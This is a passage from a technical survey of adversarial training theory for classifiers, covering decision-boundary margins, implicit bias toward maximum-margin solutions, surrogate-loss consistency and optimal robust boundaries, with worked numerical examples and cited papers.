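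For the earlier linear classifier with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, the formula predicts that the training step raises the l-infinity margin of the point $(2,1)$ by 0.080. The actual increase was 0.076. The two differ slightly because the formula is exact only for infinitesimal steps.

With two classes, a training step on one image alone does not move the boundary closer to that image if the budget equals the margin and the attack ends exactly at the nearest boundary point. The step changes the weights in the direction of $\nabla_\theta g$ at the attacked image, and the formula multiplies this change by $\nabla_\theta g$ at the boundary point. When the attack ends at that point, the two gradients are the same, so their product cannot be negative. If the attack ends elsewhere, the sign of the product depends on how similar the two gradients are.

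A larger budget can take the attacked image further from the original, and there is some evidence that the loss gradients on the two images then agree less. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) compares these gradients and bounds the conflict between them in terms of the budget and the number of input dimensions. In its experiments, clean and robust accuracy both fell as the budget and the conflict increased together, so the experiments cannot show that the conflict itself lowered accuracy.

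*ExGrad* (2026) argues that the angles between gradients do not directly measure their effect on margins, and that an update direction that reduces one loss can still shrink the margins of some adversarial examples. The effects of several losses on margins can add up or cancel, and whether they do can change with the batch and the stage of training.

### Two images that share their weights

In a batch, the boundary speed at one image is the average of the contributions from all the images. For a linear classifier with two classes and no negative inputs, a step on an image always moves the boundary away from that image and others of its class, and towards images of the other class. Whether an image's margin grows or shrinks depends on which contributions are larger.

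Suppose the linear classifier above must separate the point $(2,1)$ from a point of the other class at $(0,1)$, with an l-infinity budget of 0.8. Their margins are 0.71 and 0.14, both smaller than the budget. The points are 2 apart, and a vertical boundary halfway between them would give each a margin of 1, so the classifier could be robust at both points.

The attacked version of $(0,1)$ has a loss of 4.6, while that of $(2,1)$ has a loss of 1.0, so the first influences the weights more. By the formula, $(2,1)$ contributes 0.12 to its own boundary speed, and $(0,1)$ contributes −0.18 to it. The boundary therefore moves towards $(2,1)$. The table shows both margins over seven steps with a learning rate of 1.

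| Steps | Margin of $(2,1)$ | Margin of $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The first step reduces the average loss under attack from 2.8 to 2.1, but the attacked loss on $(2,1)$ rises from 1.0 to 1.3. The theorem does not apply to this point because its assumption fails there. The margin shrinks for three steps and then recovers as the boundary turns towards the vertical. After seven steps, both points are robust at the training budget.

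### Conflicting movement in a trained network

Xu and colleagues measured boundary speeds on CIFAR-10 in two partly trained 18-layer networks. One, given standard training, had 85% clean accuracy and no robustness. The other, given adversarial training, had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy. For each network, they computed a step of adversarial training at 8/255 on one batch of training images and used the formula to find how the boundary would move relative to every correctly classified image in that batch.

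Among the images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% had a negative speed in the first network and 29.4% in the second. The training step was moving the boundary closer to these images, even though the step was computed from them. It still helped most of the vulnerable images, whereas about half the speeds would be negative if the direction of movement were unrelated to the images.

The accuracy of these percentages depends on finding the nearest boundary point. Xu and colleagues ran FAB for 100 iterations and checked whether each point it found met the conditions for being the nearest in its neighbourhood. They kept only the points that passed, about 85%. A point that passes may still not be the nearest overall. If another part of the boundary is closer, the true margin can grow while the measured one shrinks, or the reverse.

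They also replaced the networks' batch normalisation layers, which behave differently in training and testing, so that the boundary would be the same in both. The results might differ somewhat for networks that keep those layers, as most do.

A negative speed means the margin is shrinking at that instant. It does not show how much margin the image loses, because Xu and colleagues rescaled the speeds so that the largest was 1. In the percentages, an image that is barely losing margin counts as much as one that is losing it quickly. Each percentage comes from a single batch, so the close agreement between the two networks may be a coincidence.

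One step also cannot show what margin an image will end up with. In the example with two points, one of the two vulnerable points had a negative speed at the first step, but both later became robust. To find out whether the same images keep losing margin, researchers would have to follow individual images over many steps. Ding and colleagues came closer to this by tracking 500 images, but their published histograms show only how many margins were small at each epoch, not whether the small margins belonged to the same images.

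An image may have a negative speed for either of two reasons, which this measurement can't distinguish. The loss at the image's attacked version may be a poor guide to its margin, as in the theorem's third case, or other images in the batch may have had a stronger influence on the weights. Computing the speed from each image's own gradient would separate the two causes. Giving each image a better budget should help if the first cause dominates, but if the second does, the training method has to change how much weight it gives to different images.

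Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement throughout a full run of adversarial training, leaving out the first ten epochs because the network still classified too few images correctly. The share of vulnerable images with negative speeds fell as training went on but never reached zero, so the conflict is not limited to the two networks in the first experiment.

Some of the conflicting movement also depends on the training method. In the network with standard training, most margins were below 4/255, and a step of adversarial training moved the decision boundary toward 29.2% of the images in that range (a negative speed). On the same network and batch, a step of DyART, a method that Xu and colleagues designed to favour the smallest margins, reduced the share to 15.3%. Changing the training method therefore avoided nearly half of the conflicting movement, at least for that step.

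## When minimising the adversarial loss yields the largest margin

For some data, minimising the adversarial loss with a fixed budget leads to the largest margin that any classifier of the same kind can have, even if the budget is much smaller than that margin. The proofs cover linear classifiers and training data that a linear boundary can separate while leaving room for the whole budget around every example.

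### Two points and a threshold

Suppose the input is a single number, and the training set has one negative example at −1 and one positive example at +1. The classifier's score is $w(x-b)$ with $w>0$, so its decision boundary is a threshold at $b$, and the two margins are $1+b$ and $1-b$. At a budget of 0.3, every threshold between −0.7 and 0.7 has zero adversarial error, so minimising the error count could leave one margin barely above 0.3.

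The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, does distinguish between them. The worst attack moves each point 0.3 towards the threshold, so the adversarial loss is

$$L(w,b)=\log\big(1+e^{-w(0.7-b)}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{-w(0.7+b)}\big).$$

For any fixed $w$, this function is strictly convex in $b$ and has the same value at $b$ and $-b$. Its minimum is therefore at $b=0$, where both margins are 1. With $w=5$, the loss is 0.06 at $b=0$, 0.13 at $b=0.3$ and 0.32 at $b=0.5$.

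But training also changes $w$, and as $w$ grows, the loss approaches zero for every threshold between −0.7 and 0.7. A threshold at 0.5 with $w=20$ has a loss of 0.02, lower than that of the centred threshold with $w=5$. No finite $w$ minimises the loss, and the value it approaches doesn't determine $b$. The centred threshold needs the smallest $w$ to reach any given small loss, and gradient descent converges to it. This is an example of implicit bias, where many solutions fit the training objective equally well and the optimiser converges to a particular one.

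The same argument holds when the budget is zero, so standard training also ends at $b=0$. In this example, the loss and the optimiser produce the large margin, and the budget only affects how quickly training reaches it.

### Reaching the budget quickly

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) and *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) extend this result to inputs with any number of dimensions. Both papers assume two classes, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, and an attack that always finds the worst perturbation. They also assume that the budget $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the largest margin that such a classifier can give all the training examples at once.

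Li and colleagues prove that, under l2 attacks and with small enough steps, the weights converge in direction to those of the support vector machine, which maximises the smallest margin. The attack lowers every example's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is equivalent to subtracting $\varepsilon$ from every margin. The same boundary therefore maximises the smallest margin before and after the attack.

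Charles and colleagues bound the number of training steps needed for every margin to reach $\varepsilon$. If the average adversarial loss over $n$ examples is at most $\log 2/n$, no example can have a loss above $\log 2$, so the classifier gets every example right under attack (apart from ties). After $t$ steps the loss is roughly proportional to $1/t$, so the required number of steps grows only slightly faster than $n/(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2$, whereas standard training may need exponentially many.

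Their example of this has a single positive training point at $(1,0)$ and a poor starting classifier. Take starting weights of $(0,10)$, a step size of 1 and a budget of 0.9. Standard training changes only the first weight, which grows like $\log t$. To give the point a margin of 0.9, the first weight has to reach 20.6, which takes about 930 million steps. Adversarial training also shrinks the second weight, because a longer weight vector makes the attack more damaging. After 13 steps the weights are about $(5.7,2.6)$ and the margin is 0.91. (For starting weights $(0,c)$, Charles and colleagues put the minimum for standard training at $e^{c/(1-\varepsilon)}$ steps. This is $e^{100}$ here, far more than the direct calculation gives, but the true number still grows exponentially with $c$.)

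In experiments on synthetic points and on measurements of iris flowers, adversarial training quickly reached a margin equal to the budget. The margin then grew slowly, at a roughly logarithmic rate.

That slow improvement depends on a loss that stays above zero for correct answers. Charles and colleagues also analyse an adversarial version of the perceptron, an older algorithm whose loss is zero for every correct answer. If all inputs have length at most 1, it stops after at most $\big(\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\big)^2$ updates. The margin is then guaranteed to be at least $\varepsilon$, but the algorithm does not enlarge it further.

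Fitting attacked examples without following a gradient can be much worse. Suppose each round adds new attacked examples to the training set, and the trainer then picks any linear classifier that separates all the examples collected so far. Charles and colleagues prove that, even with only two original points, unlucky choices of classifier can keep the margin below the attack budget for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension.

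### When the attack is not l2

If the attack uses another norm, adversarial training and standard training generally end at different boundaries. An l-infinity attack lowers every score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, while gradient descent still favours weights with a small l2 norm. Li and colleagues show that the weights converge to the direction that solves

$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big),$$

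where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class. They call this the maximum mixed-norm margin. The resulting classifier has an l-infinity margin of at least $\varepsilon$, but this need not be the largest possible.

With two positive examples at $(0.5,0.25)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, the formula gives the solution for each budget. The table lists the margin of the closer example.

| l-infinity budget | Direction of the weights | l-infinity margin | l2 margin |
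|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.417 | 0.559 |
| 0.1 | (8, 3) | 0.432 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | (6, 1) | 0.464 | 0.534 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The largest possible l-infinity margin in this example is 0.5. With the budget fixed at 0.1, even unlimited training leaves the margin below 0.5, although it is more than four times the budget. Raising the budget to 0.25 increases the l-infinity margin to 0.5 but reduces the l2 margin.

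### How long the limit takes

The theorems describe the limit of infinitely many training steps. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that under l-infinity attacks gradient descent converges to the mixed-norm direction with any constant step size. Li and colleagues' earlier result required step sizes exponentially small in the number of dimensions. After $t$ steps, the distance between the normalised weights and their limit is at most of order $\log\log t/\log t$.

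This rate cannot be improved in general, because the two points in the table above attain it at a budget of 0.25. With a step size of 1, a continuous-time approximation gives an l-infinity margin of about 0.46 after a million steps and 0.47 after a trillion, compared with 0.5 in the limit. Both margins are far above the budget, so in this case stopping early gives a smaller margin but still provides the robustness that the training was meant to achieve.

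Other optimisers converge much faster. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, divide the step size by the current loss so that steps do not shrink as the loss falls. The table gives each rate after $T$ steps, omitting constants and the dependence on the number of examples.

| Training | Attack norm | Rate | What the rate measures |
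|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, budget tuned to $T$ | l2 | $\log T/\sqrt T$ | 1 − cosine of the angle to the limit |
| Li and colleagues, fixed budget | other norms | $1/\log T$ | 1 − cosine of the angle to the limit |
| Feng and Paudice | l-infinity | $\log\log T/\log T$ | distance between normalised weights |
| Wang and colleagues | $\ell_s$, $1<s\le2$ | $1/T$ | shortfall in the mixed-norm margin |
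| Wang and colleagues, with acceleration | $\ell_s$, $1<s\le2$ | $1/T^2$ | shortfall in the mixed-norm margin |
| Wang and colleagues, with acceleration | $\ell_s$, $2<s<\infty$ | $1/T$ | shortfall in the mixed-norm margin |

Standard gradient descent approaches its limit at a rate of only $1/\log T$. The rate in the first row of the table is much faster, but it requires a budget only about $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ below the largest possible margin, so that margin must be known almost exactly before training. The rates of Wang and colleagues do not require this knowledge, but they do not cover l-infinity attacks, the most common kind.

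Feng and Paudice prove that even with linear classifiers, for any positive budget and any number of training steps, there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still above a constant that depends only on the budget. The loss can also rise infinitely often during training, whereas in standard training the loss eventually falls at every step.

### A budget that the data cannot meet

Li and colleagues prove that once the budget exceeds the largest margin the data allow, the adversarial loss has a finite minimum, and minimising it is equivalent to standard training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The minimum is finite because some attacked examples must remain misclassified, and larger weights would increase the loss on them.

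For example, suppose the threshold classifier is trained on nine positive examples at 1, one hard positive example at 0 and ten negative examples at −1. A threshold of −0.5 maximises the smallest margin, giving the hard example a margin of 0.5. The table shows where minimising the adversarial logistic loss puts the threshold.

| Budget | Threshold | Margin of the hard example | Margin of the other positives | Margin of the negatives |
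|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

At a budget of 0.3, the threshold moves to the largest-margin position as training continues. At 0.6, no threshold makes both the hard example and the negatives robust. The ten negatives outweigh the single hard example, so the threshold moves towards the hard example. That example stays correctly classified, but its margin falls to less than a quarter of its value at 0.3. The other 19 examples are robust at every budget in the table.

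In this example, too large a budget produces the small positive margins that adversarial training should remove. The table gives the exact minimum of the loss (or its limit, at 0.3), so the loss itself causes these margins, not a weak attack or early stopping.

### The optimiser's own norm

Gradient descent favours weights with a small l2 norm because its steps are steepest in that norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, is steepest in the l1 norm. Sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, is steepest in the l-infinity norm. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that, for a linear classifier and infinitesimal steps, each method maximises the smallest score under attack divided by the norm of the weights, using the norm in which that method is steepest.

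Coordinate descent therefore suits l-infinity attacks. The attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from each score, and dividing by $\|w\|_1$ gives the l-infinity margin minus $\varepsilon$. Maximising this difference also maximises the margin, whatever the budget $\varepsilon$. For the two points at $(0.5,0.25)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, coordinate descent would end at the direction $(1,0)$ even with a budget of zero, while gradient descent needs a budget of 0.25 to get there.

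Tsilivis and colleagues also show that the solution minimises a weighted sum of the optimiser's norm and the dual of the attack norm, while keeping every score above a fixed level. The weight on the dual norm grows with the budget. All the optimisers reach the same solution at the largest budget that still allows separation, so the choice of optimiser matters most at budgets between zero and that maximum.

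In simulations with l-infinity attacks, the choice of optimiser also affected robustness on new data. When both the inputs and the correct weights had few zeros, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well in standard training. But in adversarial training with few examples, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent than for gradient descent. A small l1 norm isn't always better for robustness, though. Gradient descent could do at least as well when the inputs had few nonzero values and the correct weights had many.

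The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart at an l-infinity budget of 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test images, averaged over three runs. Gradient descent did better in convolutional networks. These comparisons used robust accuracy at the training budget, so they don't show whether either optimiser produced larger margins overall.

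### Deep networks

For deep networks, the corresponding theorems concern a different kind of margin. They mostly cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks, which replace negative values inside the network with zero, have this property if they have no bias terms and no connections that skip layers. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, study the normalised margin

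$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\min_i\frac{y_i f(x_i;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

under standard training. It is the smallest logit margin, adjusted for the size of the weights. They prove that a smooth version of it never decreases once the training loss is small enough to guarantee that every example is correctly classified.

For a linear classifier and the right norm, the normalised margin equals the input margin. In a deep network, it is a margin in the space of weights, and a larger value need not mean a larger distance to the decision boundary. Combined with the Lipschitz bound, it guarantees some distance, but usually a short one. On some datasets, standard training of a two-layer ReLU network converges to a network that small perturbations can fool, even though a robust one exists. The proof relies on the same bias towards large normalised margins.

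Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*, treat adversarial training. For deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together without any nonlinear steps, they prove that the product converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution for the original data. For nonlinear homogeneous networks, Lyu and Zhu prove that the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

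$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y_i f(x_i+\delta;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

A network that meets the constraints is robust at every training example up to $\varepsilon$. Beyond $\varepsilon$, the optimisation problem only makes the weights small and has no term for distance.

A stationary point is one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that every optimal solution must satisfy these conditions, but a point that satisfies them may not be optimal. In some cases it is not even locally optimal.

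The theorem also assumes that the adversarial loss approaches zero, so the network must become robust on all its training images. The CIFAR-10 network that Ding and colleagues trained at an l2 budget of 2.5 was far from robust on all of them. The residual networks in most experiments are also not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves approximate versions of the stationary-point result for some of these networks, but only for standard training.

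The architecture can change which margin the optimiser tends to maximise, even when the set of possible classifiers stays the same. Tsilivis and colleagues replace each weight of a linear classifier with a difference of two squares, $w_j=u_j^2-v_j^2$. The smallest possible value of $u_j^2+v_j^2$ for a given $w_j$ is $|w_j|$, so a small l2 norm of the new weights means a small l1 norm of the original ones. Gradient descent on this network therefore tends towards the same kind of solution as coordinate descent on the ordinary classifier, a kind suited to resisting l-infinity attacks. The proof guarantees only a stationary point, though Tsilivis and colleagues expect it to be the true optimum. No comparable translation from weights to input distances exists for general deep networks.

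### When a low loss does not mean a low error

Adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, in the hope of also minimising adversarial error. A cross-entropy near zero under attack guarantees a low adversarial error. But if the data do not allow a loss near zero, a classifier can have almost the lowest possible loss and still make far more errors than necessary.

Suppose an input $x$ is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no perturbation can raise its error. If its score is always 1, its expected logistic loss is 0.813. Another classifier has scores near $x$ that vary between 0.01 and −0.01, so an attacker can always find a point with the wrong sign. Its adversarial error is 100%, yet its adversarial loss is only 0.698, close to the minimum of $\log 2$, or 0.693.

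The same problem affects every convex surrogate. If $\phi(z)$ is the loss at a score of $z$ in favour of the correct class, convexity implies that

$$\tfrac12\phi(a)+\tfrac12\phi(-a)\ \ge\ \phi(0).$$

When the classes are equally likely, a score of zero is therefore at least as good as committing to either answer. Without an attacker this is harmless, because both answers are equally accurate. But an attacker can exploit it, because a tiny change in a score near zero can flip its sign, which puts both answers within the attacker's budget.

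Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that a surrogate $\phi$ avoids this failure for every distribution if and only if, at an input whose two labels are equally likely, some nonzero score has an expected loss below $\phi(0)$. A ramp that falls from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at a score of 1, and is flat on either side, meets this condition because its expected loss at such an input is 1 for a score of zero and 0.5 for a score of 1. However, the ramp is not convex, and its gradient is zero on the flat parts, so gradient methods have no direction to follow there. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, found that convex losses fail in similar ways when the classifier must come from a restricted family, such as linear classifiers.

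These results concern adversarial error, so avoiding the failure would not by itself make margins large. In the example with thresholds between −0.7 and 0.7, any threshold in that range could minimise a consistent loss.

### When the attack maximises the wrong quantity

With more than two classes, the surrogate can also mislead the attacker. Suppose one perturbation of an image leaves the correct class with a probability of 30% and each of nine rivals with about 8%. The classifier is still right, and cross-entropy is 1.20. Another perturbation gives the correct class 45% and one rival 50%, so the classifier is now wrong, but cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and miss the error.

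Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, therefore give the attacker and the trainer different objectives. For each rival class, the attacker maximises the rival's logit minus the correct class's logit, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If the maximisation succeeds, the attacker finds a misclassification whenever one exists within the budget. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy at the perturbed image. Robey and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of ordinary adversarial training, without the loss of test robustness that often occurs late in training. The method corrects the choice of perturbation but still uses the same budget for every image.

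### Training too long against one attack

Alternating between attack and training can fail even when each side finds its best response. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier with many weakly informative features. A feature is non-robust if its average value in each class is within the l-infinity budget of zero, so an attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

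Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and the attack budget is 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack shifts the positive-class average to −0.01. The trainer fits the attacked data and makes the weight negative. The next attack shifts the positive-class average to 0.03, and the trainer makes the weight positive again. The weight keeps changing sign, and Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough such features the classifier never converges.

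The game does have an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. All its equilibria have the same classifier, which ignores the non-robust features. The equilibrium attack shifts the average of each non-robust feature exactly to zero, so that the trainer gains nothing from using it. (For more general classifiers, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist if both sides can choose at random.)

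Minimising the worst-case loss directly, with the attack written as a function of the weights, also leads to the robust classifier. Balcan and colleagues compared this with alternating training on synthetic data with 2,000 dimensions. One robust feature matched the correct label 70% of the time, and the rest were non-robust. The alternating method reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so every point was correctly classified but had a margin within the attack budget. Direct minimisation reached 70% for both clean and robust accuracy.

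The failure depends on how many gradient steps the trainer takes per attack. On MNIST zeros and ones, with a budget of 64/255, the two methods had similar robust accuracy with one step. With two steps, the alternating method's robust accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and with three by almost 20. A single step is safer because Danskin's theorem justifies the update only at the weights that were attacked. After that step, the old attack may no longer be the worst one. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new attack for every weight update, so it largely avoids this particular failure.

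## The best possible decision boundary at a given budget

Some small margins would remain even if training data were unlimited, the classifier could represent any boundary, and the optimiser always found the lowest adversarial error. Where two classes overlap, any boundary between them has to pass through regions where inputs occur, and the inputs next to it have small margins.

### The best threshold

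Suppose the input is a single number, with the negative class mostly on the left and the positive class mostly on the right. Let $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by that class's share of the data. With the threshold at $b$, an attacker can cause an error on every negative input above $b-\varepsilon$ and every positive input below $b+\varepsilon$. The adversarial error is therefore

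$$E(b)=\int_{b-\varepsilon}^{\infty}p_0(x)\,dx+\int_{-\infty}^{b+\varepsilon}p_1(x)\,dx.$$

Moving the threshold slightly to the right makes the negative inputs near $b-\varepsilon$ robust but exposes the positive inputs near $b+\varepsilon$. At the best threshold these effects cancel:

$$p_0(b-\varepsilon)=p_1(b+\varepsilon).$$

García Trillos and Murray (2020) derive this condition in *Adversarial Classification*. It compares the densities at two points $2\varepsilon$ apart when there is an attacker, and otherwise puts the boundary where the two classes are equally likely, as the Bayes classifier does.

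Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 0.5. For any budget below 1, the condition holds only at $b=0$, so the Bayes classifier is also the best classifier under attack.

| Budget | Classifier | Misclassified | Correct, margin within the budget | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | threshold at 0 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
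| 0.5 | threshold at 0 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| 0.75 | threshold at 0 | 2.3% | 28.6% | 30.9% |
| 1 | threshold at 0 | 2.3% | 47.7% | 50% |
| 1 | constant answer | 50% | 0% | 50% |

At a budget of 0.5, no classifier has an adversarial error below 15.9%. An attacker could ignore the classifier and move every negative input 0.5 to the right and every positive input 0.5 to the left. The bell curves would then have their centres at −0.5 and +0.5, and even the Bayes classifier for these shifted curves misclassifies 15.9% of inputs. A classifier that leaves fewer than 13.6% of inputs correctly classified but within 0.5 of the decision boundary must therefore misclassify more than 2.3%. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses the same shifting argument in any number of dimensions, for bell curves with equal covariances, and finds that a linear classifier reaches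 the bound.

*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) extends the idea to any two distributions. If a negative and a positive input are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier cannot be robust on both, because an attacker can move them to the same point. The lowest possible adversarial error depends on how much of one class can be matched with the other in such pairs. In the example, 31.7% of each class can be paired at a budget of 0.5, so the lowest possible adversarial error is half of that, or 15.9%.

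For a finite set of images, this bound stays at zero until the budget reaches half the smallest distance between classes. On the CIFAR-10 training images, half that distance is more than three times the usual budget of 8/255, so overlap between the classes can't explain the small margins of training images at that budget. Overlap could explain some small margins on new images, if photographs of different classes can be closer together than those in the training set.

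At a budget of 1, every threshold in the example has an adversarial error of exactly 50%, the same as a classifier that always gives one answer. Above 1, always giving one answer is better than using any threshold. The collapse of the CIFAR-10 network trained at 24/255 is different, because increasing the budget gradually avoided it and kept clean accuracy at 58%.

If one class is more common, the best threshold moves as the budget grows. With 80% negative inputs and the same bell curves, the condition gives $b=0.173/(1-\varepsilon)$. The threshold rises from 0.17 without an attacker to 0.35 with a budget of 0.5, which raises the error on unperturbed positive inputs from 4.9% to 9.6%. As the budget approaches 1, the threshold goes to infinity and the classifier stops recognising the rare class. A large budget can thus turn small positive margins into errors on the rarer class, even when training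 finds the best possible boundary.

### Boundary length as a penalty

In more than one dimension, the best boundary also depends on its length. Let $A$ be the region that the classifier labels positive. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove the identity

$$\text{adversarial error}=\text{ordinary error}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

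where $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$ is the share of the data in two strips along the boundary. One strip contains the negative inputs outside $A$ but within $\varepsilon$ of it, and the other contains the positive inputs inside $A$ but within $\varepsilon$ of its edge. These are the inputs that the classifier gets right with margins within the budget, so the identity divides the adversarial error in the same way as the robustness curves do. It holds exactly, for every budget and every way of measuring distance.

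$\mathrm{Per}$ stands for perimeter. A strip of width $\varepsilon$ along a boundary of length $\ell$ has an area of about $\varepsilon\ell$, so a longer boundary has more inputs near it. Replacing a straight boundary with a zigzag of 45-degree segments makes it 41% longer and, if inputs are evenly spread, puts about 41% more of them within a small budget of it. The zigzag is worthwhile only if it corrects enough ordinary errors to offset the extra inputs near the boundary.

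Length counts for more where there are more data. If the densities are continuous, then as the budget shrinks,

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)\ \to\ \int_{\partial A}(p_0+p_1),$$

the length of the boundary weighted by the density of inputs along it. In one dimension the boundary is a point, and the penalty is simply the density there times the budget. For the two bell curves this gives 1.1% at a budget of 0.1, against a true value of 1.3%. At 0.5 it gives 5.4% instead of 13.6%, because the density rises quickly on both sides of the boundary. The weighted length is thus a good guide only for budgets over which the density hardly changes.

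When many classifiers minimize ordinary error, a small budget also determines which of them is best. Suppose that both classes are equally likely at every point in some region. A classifier can divide the region in any way without changing its ordinary error, so there are many Bayes classifiers, but their adversarial errors differ. In one dimension, if the total density in that region has a symmetric dip at 0.4, the condition $p_0(b-\varepsilon)=p_1(b+\varepsilon)$ puts the threshold at 0.4, where the fewest inputs are close to it.

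Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove a general version of this. As the budget goes to zero, some subsequence of the best classifiers under attack approaches a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted boundary length. The theorem allows densities that jump, but the total density must stay above a positive constant throughout the domain. It also needs a regularity condition, which holds if the boundary of that Bayes classifier is sufficiently smooth.

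Photographs may not meet the condition on the density, since large parts of the space between them could be empty. A boundary that runs through a gap wider than $2\varepsilon$ can have no inputs in its two strips. All such boundaries have the same adversarial error, and the one that training reaches depends on the loss and the optimiser, as it did for the two training points at −1 and +1.

### Why boundaries become smoother

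The condition for the best threshold has a counterpart for curved boundaries. In two dimensions and under l2 attacks, García Trillos and Murray find that a smooth boundary with the lowest adversarial error satisfies

$$p_1(x-\varepsilon\nu)\,(1-\kappa\varepsilon)=p_0(x+\varepsilon\nu)\,(1+\kappa\varepsilon)$$

at each of its points $x$. Here $\nu$ is the direction pointing straight out of the positive region, and $\kappa$ is the curvature, which is 1 for a circle of radius 1. The extra factors appear because the strip outside a curved boundary is longer than the strip inside it. For a circle of radius 1 and a budget of 0.1, they are 1.1 and 0.9. The positive density just inside must then be 22% higher than the negative density just outside, so the boundary has to move inwards to a place where the positive class is more common.

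They use such conditions to track how the best boundary moves away from that of the Bayes classifier as the budget grows from zero. Bulges in the boundary tend to shrink, as they do when a surface reduces its area, and the boundary drifts towards regions with less data. In one dimension they prove that, under mild assumptions, the resulting equations give the best classifier for all budgets up to some positive limit. In higher dimensions the result depends on the equations having smooth solutions, which nobody has proved in general.

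A shorter, smoother boundary has fewer inputs within the budget's distance of it, but it does not enlarge every margin. When a circular boundary around the positive class shrinks, the margins of negative inputs outside it grow, while those of positive inputs inside it shrink by the same amount. Positive inputs near the edge end up outside the circle and are misclassified.

### How far the best boundary moves

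*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the best region under attack and the region of the Bayes classifier. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. If it has corners, the bound is a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is much larger for small budgets.

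Two of their examples show where these rates come from. Suppose that the difference between the class densities equals the distance to the Bayes boundary, and that each unit of boundary length adds a penalty of $\varepsilon$. If the positive region is a disc of radius 1, shrinking its radius by $r$ adds about $\pi r^2$ to the ordinary error and reduces the length penalty by $2\pi\varepsilon r$. The sum of the error and the penalty is lowest at about $r=\varepsilon$.

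Suppose the positive region has a right-angled corner and the classifier rounds it off with an arc of radius $r$. This shortens the boundary by $(2-\pi/2)r$, which saves about $0.43\,\varepsilon r$. It adds only about $0.019\,r^3$ of ordinary error, because the area removed is small and the classes are almost equally likely there. The best radius is about $2.7\sqrt\varepsilon$, which moves the boundary back from the tip by about $1.1\sqrt\varepsilon$. At a budget of 0.01, the boundary moves back 0.11 at the corner, eleven times the 0.01 by which the disc shrinks.

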